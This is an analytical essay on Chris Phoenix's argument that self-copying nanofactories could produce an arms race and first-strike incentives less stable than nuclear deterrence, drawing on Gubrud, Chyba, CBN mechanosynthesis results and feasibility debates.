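# Chris Phoenix on arms races and military instability from molecular manufacturing

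## Chris Phoenix and the technology he had in mind

Chris Phoenix is a software engineer turned nanotechnology researcher. From 2003 on, he argued that molecular manufacturing, a technology still to be invented, could set off an arms race less stable than the nuclear one. Molecular manufacturing is the computer-controlled building of products from molecules, with each atom in a planned place. Phoenix learned of the idea in 1988 at Stanford University, in a class taught by K. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had brought it to a wide public. According to a biography on the industry site Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix took a master's degree in computer science in 1991, wrote embedded software for six years and then worked on dyslexia correction. In December 2002 he and Mike Treder, a business manager, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a non-profit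 based in New York, with Phoenix as director of research. When CRN introduced itself to the press a month later, Phoenix described its role as mainly educational (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003).

Phoenix's argument about war appears in five texts. He first set it out in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists. Two signed essays followed in 2006: "Military Implications of Molecular Manufacturing", which Nanotechnology Now published, and "The Need For Limits", which the CRN announcement *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006) lists among the first essays from the center's task force. He and Treder then wrote a chapter, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008), for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The fifth text, *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), is less direct evidence of what he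 thought, because the charity evaluator GiveWell compiled it from an interview and summarized his main points.

### How a nanofactory would work

Most research called "nanotechnology" has little to do with molecular manufacturing. It produces small structures with useful properties, and in his 2003 article Phoenix considered its risks comparable to those of other materials science. He also set aside the nanobots of science fiction, which can go anywhere and do anything, generally without regard for physics. The terms still cause confusion. In *Nanotechnology* (2024), J. Storrs Hall, a longtime advocate of molecular manufacturing, points to a cancer paper that uses the word "nanobot" 165 times for the particles of a very fine powder.

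Phoenix had in mind a nanofactory, a self-contained machine that would make large products by molecular manufacturing. In its basic operation, called mechanosynthesis, a tiny computer-controlled device holds a reactive fragment of a molecule, carries it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and presses until a chemical bond forms. Atoms of one type are all alike, so two parts from the same blueprint come out identical apart from thermal jitter. Phoenix expected this consistency to make full automation possible.

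One such operation adds almost nothing, which is why size matters so much. In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005), a paper he had first presented to a committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, Phoenix worked out how long a tool needs to make its own weight in product:

time = mass of the tool ÷ (operations per second × mass added per operation)

A scanning probe microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, might weigh two kilograms, measure ten centimeters and carry out ten operations a second. A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. The microscope would therefore need about 10²⁵ seconds, or some 300 million billion years. (Phoenix wrote 10²⁶ seconds. His own inputs give the smaller number, and the slip does not hurt his case.)

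Shrinking a tool to a tenth of its length cuts its mass to a thousandth and makes it work roughly ten times as fast, because small things have less far to move. The time it takes to make its own mass therefore falls by a factor of 10,000, the fourth power of the shrinkage. A tool a million times smaller than the microscope, 100 nanometers across, could make its own mass in ten seconds, or 100 on Phoenix's figure. That assumes ten million operations a second, about ten times the pace of the fastest known enzymes. Phoenix thought that even 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, would make a very worthwhile technology.

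A tool that small can make only small things, so a nanofactory would run vast numbers of them side by side. Each would build a "nanoblock", large enough to contain a computer or a motor but small enough for one device to finish in a few hours. Simple robotics would then fasten the blocks together into a large product, a process that Phoenix and others call convergent assembly. Product designers would choose from a stock of tested blocks without thinking about atoms, much as programmers don't think about transistors. Phoenix proposed including spares to cover for parts that fail. If each device has less than a 3% chance of failing, eight devices plus one spare are more reliable than a single device. He judged waste heat a significant but not insurmountable problem.

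A nanofactory's products would include other nanofactories. Phoenix calculated that even a deliberately primitive design might build a copy of itself, or one twice as big, in less than a day. If each factory copies itself daily, one becomes 2³⁰ in thirty days, given enough feedstock and power. This is the "billion factories in a month" in the GiveWell notes. Such growth by repeated doubling is called exponential manufacturing. It also lowers prices, because a factory that costs no more than its other products adds almost nothing to the price of what it makes. Feedstock, energy and license fees would make up most of that price.

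The military argument depends mainly on the factory's ability to make more factories. Stronger materials and smaller computers would improve weapons in ways that soldiers already know. But with factories that make factories, the number of weapons a country can field would depend less on the size of its industry.

### Gray goo

A nanofactory would sit in one place, connected to supplies of prepared chemicals, energy and cooling. In the gray goo scenario, by contrast, tiny machines run loose and consume the living world to copy themselves. Phoenix accepted that physics seems to permit such machines but thought they would be very hard to build. According to the GiveWell notes, each one would need a mobile miniature nanofactory, an equally mobile processor for raw material, a small and efficient computer, and a system for harvesting what it needs, and it would have to be too small for anyone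 to clean up easily.

Gray goo would make a poor weapon, and a state with nanofactories would have better options. Phoenix wrote in his Nanotechnology Now essay that gray goo would be harder to guide than a biological weapon and slower than a device designed simply to break its target, and that defenders could detect it and clean it up.

He never dismissed the danger entirely, and he seems to have taken it somewhat more seriously over time. The 2003 article already mentions release by terrorists, saboteurs or irresponsible hobbyists, and warns that the machines would have no natural enemies. Speaking for CRN in a March 2006 interview with Nanotechnology Now, he and Treder conceded that the center had generally played down accidental release, and said it would be irresponsible not to study deliberate release further. By 2014 he thought it likely that someone would eventually try to make gray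 goo. This is hard to reconcile with his 2006 remark that nobody would bother to develop it as a weapon, unless he had in mind a vandal with no military purpose. He considered war the greatest danger throughout, and in the 2006 interview the two founders called it "the most threatening and least understood danger".

### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book of calculations from known physics. He estimated that a single device could perform more than a million operations a second, and that a production system could double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins, as proof that molecular machines can follow a program to build things.

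Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought the scheme impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a reaction depends on many neighboring atoms at once. A machine would need many manipulator arms to control them all, and the arms, themselves made of atoms, would not fit. This was the "fat fingers" problem. He added a "sticky fingers" problem, which was that the atom would often stick to the arm. Drexler and his colleagues answered that many reactions have only two partners, one of which can stay fixed in place, and that neither problem stops the ribosome from working. In December 2003 Smalley raised a different objection. He granted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but they do it in water, and he doubted that anything like them could work outside it. Drexler replied that his machines needed neither enzymes nor solvent.

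By then, Phoenix had declared the matter settled. In his Federation of American Scientists article from the summer of 2003, he wrote that the best arguments of intelligent critics "have been refuted in detail" and that nobody had found a significant error in *Nanosystems* in a decade. That was too strong. The last round of the exchange with Smalley had not yet taken place, and a design with no known errors can still depend on reactions that nobody has carried out.

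Later reviewers made roughly this point. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), which uses another common name for molecular manufacturing, reports that in 2006 a National Academy of Sciences committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But the committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature, though it may have been considering an older, looser version of the idea.

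Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, found "little consensus" on whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. The people it interviewed generally found some form of it plausible in principle. But the physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work for only a limited range of materials, and another physicist, Richard Jones, did not see how anyone would get from soft, biological-style machines to the hard ones in Drexler's designs. The investigation was brief, its five interviewees included Drexler and Phoenix, and its author had once worked with Drexler. Any bias was probably toward taking the idea seriously, but the investigation still reached no conclusion.

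### The forecasts and the record

In 2003 Phoenix had very little doubt that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. He wrote that a successful program started then might need several years and billions of dollars, but that a decade later $100 million might be enough, which many companies and nations could afford. He was also sure that the field would become a research priority within a few years.

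In 2014 Phoenix told GiveWell that spending on molecular manufacturing was about $1 million a year, assuming there was no secret project. The U.S. government's nanotechnology program was budgeting more than $1.5 billion a year at about that time, but had no focused effort on molecular manufacturing. Phoenix blamed skepticism, and also leaders of the nanotechnology industry who feared that talk of dangers would lose them their funding. Jones said progress was slow because the science is hard. He told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field, which is more than Phoenix had once hoped the finished technology would cost to develop.

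His estimate of spending may have missed some private work. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, one of the principal scientists at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory Corporation in 2017. Phoenix predicted in 2006 that someone would probably launch a nanofactory program within a few years, and that prediction looks close to right. There has also been some public funding. Canada's government helps fund CBN, and the U.S. Department of Energy has described a project on three-dimensional mechanosynthesis.

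CBN's results give the best picture of where the technology stands. Its researchers began by pulling single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) shows this procedure in diagrams. In May 2026 they reported adding carbon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement. Tall molecules stand on a silicon surface, and a flat-topped silicon chip comes down toward them. Each molecule acts as the probe for imaging the chip and also carries a pair of carbon atoms. The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site. They then strip a protective iodine atom from the molecule, line the molecule up with the site,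 switch off the voltage and close the gap in steps of 50 picometers, taking an image after each step. Once a bond has formed, they pull back, leaving the carbon pair on the chip. They use a fresh molecule for the next pair.

The first transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%, and later steps in a longer sequence succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time. The largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms. All the transfers took place at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero.

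Surface preparation mattered a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) transferred a carbon pair to bare silicon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and could aim for a particular arrangement over about five operations at most. They were far more successful at removing atoms. After they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin. They also used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

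This refutes part of Smalley's objection. The bonds formed where the experimenters pushed, in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and the carbon usually detached from the tool. The problem of scale remains. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for readers interested in cryonics, points out that Drexler never denied the need for many reactions, error correction, automation and systems integration. Nearly all of that work remains to be done. If each step succeeds 93% of the time and mistakes can't be repaired, nine steps in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Phoenix estimated that a simple processor with its sensors and power supply would need a million features.

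In his 2005 paper, Phoenix named three milestones that offer a fair way to judge how far off the technology still is: digital control over precise molecular assembly, then manufacturing systems that build more manufacturing systems, then the joining of their output into large products. He believed that researchers had almost reached the first. Twenty-one years later, CBN's work still belongs at that first milestone. Chemists make its molecular tools by ordinary synthesis, each tool delivers one load, and the apparatus builds no part of itself. The ten-year forecast was wrong, and the thirty-year forecast, which runs to 2033, leaves seven years for the two harder milestones.

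Phoenix's reasons for fearing an arms race, and a first strike to stop a rival from getting ahead, therefore depend on factories that can copy themselves quickly and make complete weapons. If such factories prove impossible, or arrive slowly and at great expense, most of what he feared does not follow. A laboratory that can only place 18 carbon atoms near absolute zero poses no military threat.

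## Why cheap, fast weapons production could invite a first strike

Phoenix thought that if several states acquired working nanofactories within a few years of one another, they would enter an arms race that rewards whoever attacks first. He never laid out the reasoning in one place, but it can be pieced together from his 2003 article, his 2006 essay on military implications and his 2014 interview. Production would grow so quickly that a short head start would become a large advantage, and neither side would know what it would face a month later because new designs would appear so fast. Attackers would probably have an advantage over defenders. A state that was ahead but expected its rival to catch up would therefore have a reason to strike before that happened.

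### Fast production and fast design

In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix expected even a primitive nanofactory to turn a design file into a finished product in a few hours. In an arms race, that speed may matter as much as the factory's ability to copy itself. Weapons programs take years partly because prototypes are slow and expensive to build, so engineers spend much of their time making sure a design will work before building it.

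In Jamais Cascio's interview *Revolution in a Box* (2006), CRN compared the change to the difference between two kinds of computer chip. A team takes several months to design a custom chip, largely because one mistake could cost millions of dollars. One person can design a reconfigurable chip in a week or two, because engineers can fix a mistake by loading a new design in seconds. CRN argued that with cheap prototypes in hours, builders of unmanned spacecraft could fly a new one every day instead of waiting three months or more. It acknowledged that safety-critical systems would gain less.

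Phoenix applied the same reasoning to weapons in his essay for Nanotechnology Now. He thought engineers might test a new type of aircraft in about a tenth of the current time and at about a tenth of the current cost, and that they would take more risks because failures would cost less. For very small devices, he suggested building millions of slightly different versions and basing the next generation on the best, so that designers could succeed without fully understanding the physics.

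He and Treder were more cautious in their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They wrote that pasting a motor into a computer design is much easier than controlling that motor in a working robot. They expected most of the effort in developing weapons that respond to their surroundings to go into software, which a nanofactory does not write. This seriously qualifies the argument, because autonomous weapons are central to the wars Phoenix described.

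Rivals would struggle to keep track of each other. If the number of factories doubled daily, an accurate count of a rival's factories would be too low by a factor of 16 after four days, and it would not show which weapons the factories were going to make. Phoenix wrote in 2003 that fast development would leave less opportunity for surveillance and more uncertainty about an enemy's future capabilities. Phoenix and Treder conceded in 2008 that uncertainty can also make governments careful, but did not say whether caution or the temptation to strike would be stronger.

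### A five-day head start

The following example, which is not Phoenix's, shows how a lead can turn into pressure to attack. Two states, A and B, have identical nanofactories that double in number every day. Both states run short of power or materials and stop at 2²⁰ nanofactories, about a million, instead of reaching a billion in a month. A starts five days before B.

| Day | A's factories | B's factories | A's lead |
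|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 32 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 | 32 to 1 |
| 21 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 16 to 1 |
| 22 | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 8 to 1 |
| 23 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 4 to 1 |
| 24 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 2 to 1 |
| 25 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | none |

Until day 20, A loses nothing by waiting, because its lead stays at 32 to 1 while its total grows. After that, the lead halves every day. Even if A's leaders do not want a war, they may reason that they will never again be this strong relative to a rival whose plans they cannot check. B's leaders can make the same calculation and will expect an attack around day 20.

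The table counts factories, not weapons. If A switches all its factories to weapons on day 20, it will have five days' output stockpiled when B catches up in factories, and B will have none. If B then switches all its factories too, A will still have twice as many weapons on day 30. A's advantage would therefore fade more slowly than the table suggests, unless older weapons quickly lost their value. Phoenix expected them to become obsolete very rapidly.

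The lead is very sensitive to the doubling time. While both sides are growing, it equals 2 raised to the power of the head start divided by the doubling time. A five-day head start gives a lead of about 1,000 to 1 if factories double every 12 hours, but only 2.4 to 1 if they double every four days.

Energy supply could slow the doubling a great deal. In a preliminary analysis of a primitive nanofactory, which he and Treder cited in 2008, Phoenix estimated that it would use about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. If each factory weighs one kilogram, A's last doubling, on day 20, uses about 105 gigawatt-hours, the output of four or five large nuclear reactors running all day. A large state could probably supply that. Continuing to a billion factories would be much harder, because the doubling on day 30 would use about 107 terawatt-hours, more than all the world's power stations generate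 in a day.

CRN answered that nanofactories could build solar arrays, which would take a few days to generate as much energy as was used to build them. But the arrays would then limit how fast production could grow. Phoenix and Treder guessed that a factory and all its supporting infrastructure might double in as little as a few days, and they called even this speculation. If doubling took four days, A would need a 20-day head start to get its 32-to-1 lead.

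They thought feedstock would be less of a problem, at perhaps a few dollars per kilogram of product. But if a shortage stopped both sides at 1,000 factories, A's lead would start to shrink on day 10 rather than day 20. If B had access to more material than A, it would overtake A instead of drawing level, which would give A a stronger reason to act. If B had less, A would keep its lead permanently and have no need to hurry.

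Design skill is harder to measure. CRN told Cascio that designers' skill would largely limit what nanofactories made until design was automated. If so, a state with better engineers might be ahead even with fewer factories.

### When a state might attack

Phoenix used "pre-emptive strike" for any attack made to forestall a rival. Strategists usually reserve the term for an attack on an enemy that seems about to strike, and call an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger "preventive war". Phoenix mostly feared preventive war.

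The clearest mismatch Phoenix describes is between a state with nanofactories and one without them. In 2006 he expected a war between them to be rapid and decisive, even against a nuclear power if politics or missile defenses kept it from using its nuclear weapons. In the example, A has this kind of advantage before day 5. Phoenix thought the advantage might tempt A to attack so that B never gets nanofactories.

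A shrinking lead is a different situation, because both sides already have the technology. Phoenix wrote in 2006 that "a substantial but decreasing lead" might bring on a strike. A is in this position from day 20 to day 25, and if it attacked, it would have to defeat an enemy that can also make weapons by the million.

In 2014 Phoenix described an attack on a country that was about to acquire the technology. According to GiveWell's summary, a government might fear that even defenses built by nanofactories could not stop weapons built by them. It might then devastate the other country's technological base or force intrusive surveillance on it. This reasoning applies even if the attacker has no nanofactory, so if B expected to come second, it could attack A before day 0.

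Phoenix and Treder also expected nanofactories to make starting a war less damaging to the aggressor. Robots could replace soldiers, at least on one side, and a victor could rebuild quickly.

In 2003 Phoenix foresaw two likely results of a first strike: global domination, with harsh measures to deny everyone else the technology, or a series of increasingly destructive wars. He also had to consider the first as a policy. He did not explain why outcomes between these two were unlikely, but the daily doubling of factories suggests a reason. Suppose A attacks on day 20 and destroys all but one of B's 32,768 factories. B could rebuild them all in fifteen days, so A would have to find every factory and keep searching indefinitely, or be ready to fight again. Phoenix wrote that once such systems had spread, preventing guerrilla use of them would require inspecting "literally every cubic millimeter"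 or watching whole populations continuously.

### Gubrud's earlier argument

Much of this reasoning predates CRN. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder called Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) the best paper to date on the danger of an unstable arms race. Gubrud, who worked at the University of Maryland, borrowed from Cold War strategy the terms "arms-race stability", meaning that neither side has a strong incentive to build up its forces, and "crisis stability", meaning that neither has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis.

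Gubrud thought that self-copying factories virtually guaranteed an unstable arms race. A country would fall behind by about a factor of two for each generation of copying it missed, and he supposed that a generation might last as little as 15 minutes. At that speed, a country that started an hour late would be behind by 16 to 1. He thought a lead of only a few to one might be enough for a first strike to succeed. The race would slow when the competitors began to exhaust their supplies of matter and energy, perhaps within hours.

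Phoenix's argument about crises applies even if neither side is ahead. He expected rival forces to mingle at sea and in orbit, with enormous numbers of small weapons close to their targets. An attacker could order all of them to strike at the same moment. The victim's warning could travel no faster than light, and the more crowded the forces became, the less time there would be to respond. Phoenix returned to the idea in 2006, writing that intermingled weapons could not remain stable for long because sooner or later someone would answer a perceived attack with a real one. Whether a full-scale war followed might depend on how people had programmed the weapons.

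Gubrud added that advanced artificial intelligence could produce the same instability without molecular manufacturing. He argued that people limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War because they got tired, made mistakes and resisted futile arms races. Machines that could run factories and plan battles would remove that limit.

Phoenix's main contribution was to explain where the speed would come from. His nanofactory design included estimates of its size, energy use and copying time. He also showed how fast prototyping could unsettle an arms race even if the number of factories stayed the same, and he took the possibility of a single winner more seriously than Gubrud did.

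Gubrud agreed that a country with a large enough lead could disarm all its rivals, but doubted that any country would get one. Universities and companies in many countries were doing the early research. Buying a lead of a few years would be very expensive, and the cost would fall so quickly that poorer rivals would not be far behind. Nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack until the new technology was highly refined, and democratic leaders would probably be reluctant to start an unprovoked war against a large country. Yet he thought the fear of such a lead was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

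Phoenix and Treder answered Gubrud in their 2008 chapter. They thought that even a few months' lead could be decisive for a country that had already prepared its designs. They also argued that if everyone accepted the case for striking first, the first country to build a nanofactory would know it was first, since otherwise someone would already have attacked it. This brief certainty would encourage it to strike at once. The inference is fragile, because a country that has not been attacked may have a rival that is hesitating for the reasons Gubrud gave or still building in secret.

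Margaret Kosal, a security scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave Gubrud some support in a broader study, *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (2014). She wrote that discoveries now spread so fast that sole ownership of a new technology is no longer enough, and may be impossible. But she was much more skeptical about the weapons themselves. She wrote that the suggestion of a new class of weapons that would alter geopolitics "remains to be realized", and she associated self-replicating assemblers with the popular hyperbole of the 1980s and 1990s.

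Kosal studied the nanotechnology that laboratories already had, with Russia as her main case. Her examples of military interest include particles that stop bleeding and materials that generate electricity from a soldier's footsteps. She noted that swarms of small machines would need breakthroughs in tiny power sources, because ordinary batteries would not be enough. Her report is good evidence that military nanotechnology in 2014 was nothing like what Phoenix feared. It does not show that he was wrong about what would happen if someone built a nanofactory, because she did not analyze that possibility.

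### Would attack beat defense?

A first strike makes sense only if it would work, and Phoenix changed his emphasis on whether it would. In 2006 he wrote that a detailed analysis of attack and defense was not yet possible. Nobody knew whether sensors could detect very small robots, whether armor could stop the range of possible weapons, or whether automated design would give the side with better software an overwhelming advantage. His estimate of how much energy construction would take was uncertain by at least a factor of ten, so he could not say whether armor would be worth making. He thought unexpected weapons could likely overwhelm a defense, but said it was unclear whether a well-planned surprise attack would bring a quick or cheap victory.

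Two years later, Phoenix and Treder still called the balance of attack and defense one of the biggest unanswered questions. They wrote that if defense proved relatively easy, several powers might coexist stably, even if some were unreliable.

By 2014 Phoenix sounded much surer. GiveWell recorded his view that it would be "much easier" to attack with nanofactories than to defend against what they made, because of the scale, quantity and variety of possible weapons. Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, had also reported an argument that defense looked harder than attack, in a 2004 article in Nanotechnology Now. But Phoenix already knew about the scale and variety of the weapons in 2006, when he thought the question was still open, and nobody had built a nanofactory or tested such a weapon since. He seems to have grown more confident on the same evidence, though GiveWell's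 summary may have left out some of his reasons or doubts.

Phoenix's argument is strongest on civilians. He thought unprotected people would be utterly vulnerable, and that a government could hardly defend a population without sealing it off from its surroundings. But killing civilians does not disarm a country, so the attacker would still face retaliation. He expected that in an all-out war between two states with nanofactories, the people and resources they were trying to protect would be gone long before either side lost the ability to fight.

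A first strike would be worthwhile only if it destroyed the enemy's weapons and factories faster than the enemy could replace them. Phoenix described nanofactories as easy to conceal and quick to copy, which makes a rival more frightening but also much harder to disarm. The intermingled fleets Gubrud described are a better target for surprise attack, but destroying them would not necessarily remove the factories at home. The case for striking first is therefore most plausible against a country that has no nanofactories yet, and weaker when both sides have them and one is losing its lead.

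Phoenix and Treder wrote in the 2008 chapter that their claim of instability needed careful scrutiny because, "if it is incorrect but accepted as plausible", it might lead governments to launch destructive attacks for no good reason.

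## Why he thought nuclear deterrence a poor guide

Phoenix took little comfort from the Cold War, the obvious objection to this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other for decades, and each feared a surprise attack, but neither launched one. He thought this restraint depended on features of nuclear weapons that the new weapons would lack.

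Strategists call the main restraint mutually assured destruction, meaning that each side can destroy the other even after a first strike. If A attacks, B uses its surviving missiles, perhaps on submarines, to destroy A's cities. A's leaders foresee this and do not attack. B's leaders know they could still retaliate, so they do not need to fire early for fear of losing their missiles. This works only if some weapons survive, the victim can identify the attacker, and leaders care about what they would lose.

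Christopher Chyba, who teaches astrophysics and international affairs at Princeton, draws the same distinction as Gubrud in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020). Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first, and arms-race stability concerns the temptation to build up. But Chyba's crisis stability also covers accidents, such as false alarms and breakdowns in command. He adds that an arms race can produce weapons that make a first strike more attractive. His example is a missile that carries several warheads. In a silo, it gives an enemy a reason to strike first, because one or two incoming warheads can destroy many. On a submarine that the enemy cannot find, it is much less of a temptation.

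### Phoenix's list of differences

In his 2006 essay for Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix listed the differences he expected to make a molecular manufacturing arms race less stable than the nuclear one. The last column uses Chyba's terms to sort them by kind of stability, which Phoenix did not do.

| Nuclear weapons | Weapons from nanofactories | Stability mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to design and build | Easy to build | Arms-race |
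| Tests easy to monitor | Tests often easy to conceal | Both |
| Indiscriminate, lasting damage | Relatively easy to control and deactivate | Crisis |
| Slow to become obsolete | Very quick to become obsolete | Both |
| Almost no peaceful use | Almost every design dual-use | Arms-race |
| Universally abhorred | Police use common | Crisis |
| Easier to stockpile than to use | Easier to use than to stockpile | Crisis |

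Phoenix wrote that the new weapons would be easy to build, but he did not say they would be easy to design. If nanofactories work as he described, the weapons would be easier to build than nuclear ones. The effect of that difference is less obvious, because the difficulty of construction did not set the size of the superpowers' arsenals. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud estimated that about 125,000 nuclear explosives had been built since 1945, and thought the superpowers could probably have built several times as many without intolerable expense. They had no reason to, since a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads. That limit would not apply to robots that fight other robots. The side with twice as many might win, so both sides would have a reason to keep building. Difficulty did more to limit the number of nuclear states than the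 size of their arsenals, and cheap production would weaken that limit too.

Concealed testing would add to the fear. Chyba argues that a state unable to see a rival's progress is more likely to assume the worst, and may then adopt a policy of using nuclear weapons more readily. Missile defenses need tests that rivals can watch, but a government can hide advances in cyber weapons or artificial intelligence until it uses them. Nanofactories could make weapons of both kinds. Engineers could test an insect-sized robot in a closed room, but they would have to test a new long-range missile in flight, where rivals could see it. Phoenix claimed only that concealment would be easy "in many cases", so his contrast with nuclear weapons holds.

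Phoenix's point that nuclear weapons become obsolete slowly is truer of warheads than of the aircraft and missiles that deliver them. Gubrud considered the arrival of ballistic missiles the most destabilizing phase of the nuclear race. Planners had to assume that an attack could destroy their bombers on the ground with only minutes of warning, and the tension culminated in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Mutually assured destruction became common sense in the decades that followed. This history weakens Phoenix's contrast because nuclear forces sometimes changed quickly. But they were most dangerous during those changes, which supports his reasoning. If nanofactory weapons became obsolete as fast as he expected, rivals might never reach a calmer period.

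The claim that nuclear technology has almost no peaceful use is the weakest on the list. Phoenix himself had named power generation and cancer treatment in his 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, where he argued that nuclear technology is good for so few things that "a fairly small international effort" had been able to keep control of various aspects of it. Hughes (2007), a public policy scholar, describes control as more difficult in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. Nuclear power produces material that states or terrorists can use in bombs, so regulators have had to permit the power while discouraging the bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had this job for decades, but Hughes wrote that the United Nations could not put enough pressure on Iraq, Iran or North Korea to make them cooperate with inspectors.

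There is still a large difference of degree, because nuclear power depends on a limited number of specialized plants, whereas the same nanofactory could make water filters and weapons on the same day. Chyba calls something with such broad uses an enabling technology, and thinks monitoring and inspection work poorly for the most widespread ones. A government could not tell how soon a rival's civilian nanofactories might be used to build an arsenal, so it would have a reason to arm as a precaution.

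The other contrasts concern how hard it is for a leader to order an attack. Phoenix expected nanofactory weapons to be easier to control and switch off than nuclear ones. He also expected police to want them, because they would offer a range of effects, keep officers out of danger and match increasingly well-armed criminals. Governments would therefore deploy military-style systems even in peacetime, and the public might get used to them. Leaders would probably find it easier to order a small, precise attack than a nuclear one, although calling nuclear weapons "universally abhorred" overstates the restraint on their use. By Gubrud's account, the United States spent the 1950s prepared to launch a massive nuclear first strike if a major war looked inevitable. The contrast with nuclear weapons applies more to the start of a war than to its later course, because Phoenix expected an all-out war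 between two nanofactory powers to be enormously destructive.

He ended the comparison by saying that nuclear weapons are easier to stockpile than to use and the new weapons would be the opposite. His co-founder Treder (2005), however, had expected in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that every country with unrestricted molecular manufacturing could cheaply stockpile huge numbers of powerful weapons. The two views are compatible if Phoenix meant that stored weapons would soon be out of date, or that a state able to build weapons overnight would not need to store many, but he did not explain. Cheap stockpiles would mainly feed an arms race, whereas weapons that are easy to use and lose their value in storage would do more harm in a crisis, because a state that waits may waste them.

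### When deterrence could still work

In the 2006 essay, Phoenix wrote that deterrence might prevent a conflict if the opponent had a comparable amount to lose. Two rich states with large populations would fit this description. Deterrence might not work at all between opponents who had very different resources or valued them very differently. A small group with one hidden nanofactory, for example, has no cities for its enemy to threaten. Phoenix thought this problem might extend even to individuals, and that states would tolerate hostile powers only as a last resort.

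In *Deterring Emergent Technologies*, the military writers Geis and Hailes (2016) also consider threats from nations, groups and individuals. They name nanotechnology among the fields whose rapid advance may prove particularly dangerous. One alternative to threatening punishment is to convince attackers that they will fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. This requires good defenses, but by 2014 Phoenix thought attack would be much easier than defense.

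He had also become more doubtful about deterrence between equals. According to GiveWell's notes, he thought attacks and defenses would be so varied and change so quickly that states might struggle to rely on a "MAD-like calculation" (one based on mutually assured destruction). Having a comparable amount to lose is not enough to deter two states if neither can work out whether it would lose it.

Phoenix's list of differences leaves out how easily a victim can tell who attacked. Chyba notes that a missile's flight will probably reveal where it came from, while certain biological and cyber attacks could be very difficult to trace. Attackers who expect to stay anonymous have less reason to fear retaliation. Tiny robots that arrive unseen could create the same problem, and if many powers had nanofactories, the victim might retaliate against the wrong one.

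### Robots at close quarters

Phoenix's prediction that someone would answer a perceived attack with a real one depends on the two sides' robots mingling closely. He expected them to mix everywhere except perhaps in a few small, fiercely defended places. All but the smallest devices would often have room for a hidden sensor or weapon, so neither side could easily tell a spy, or even a harmless machine, from an attacker.

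Normal accident theory, which Chyba applies to nuclear forces, gives some support to the prediction. According to the theory, serious failures are especially likely in systems whose parts interact in complex and unexpected ways and too fast for people to intervene. The usual safeguards do not easily prevent such failures and may make them worse. Two robotic forces at close quarters would probably meet both conditions, because each side's software would react to the other's within moments and nobody could have tested the two together beforehand.

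Phoenix made an exception for clashes in which only "inanimate hardware" is at stake, where he thought the two sides might tolerate probing attacks and small accidental ones. This is reasonable up to a point, since a robot is cheap to replace and no one dies when it is destroyed. Gubrud also expected skirmishing to begin early, as each side tried to capture and study the other's machines, but he doubted that commanders could confine a war to disputed areas.

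The exception fails if a state depends on the lost machines for warning or retaliation. Chyba reports a warning from the nuclear policy scholar James Acton that in a conventional war, China might destroy American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American defenses. Although this attack would destroy only hardware, the United States might mistake it for preparation for a nuclear strike, which could lead to nuclear war.

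Phoenix anticipated the objection that six decades without nuclear war prove that people can manage terrible weapons. He answered that on several occasions a single person or lucky event had prevented a nuclear attack. He gave no examples, but Gubrud described how close the 1962 Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war. President Kennedy did not follow his top military advisers' advice to attack Cuba at once. The Soviet commander there had standing orders to respond to an attack with tactical nuclear weapons.

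Simple arithmetic supports Phoenix. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for sixty years would be 55%. At 2% a year it would be 30%, and at 5% about 5%. Sixty years without nuclear war are therefore weak evidence that the risk was small, though they do count against a very high one. However, luck in the nuclear age does not show that nanofactories would be more dangerous, so Phoenix needed his list of differences to support that claim.

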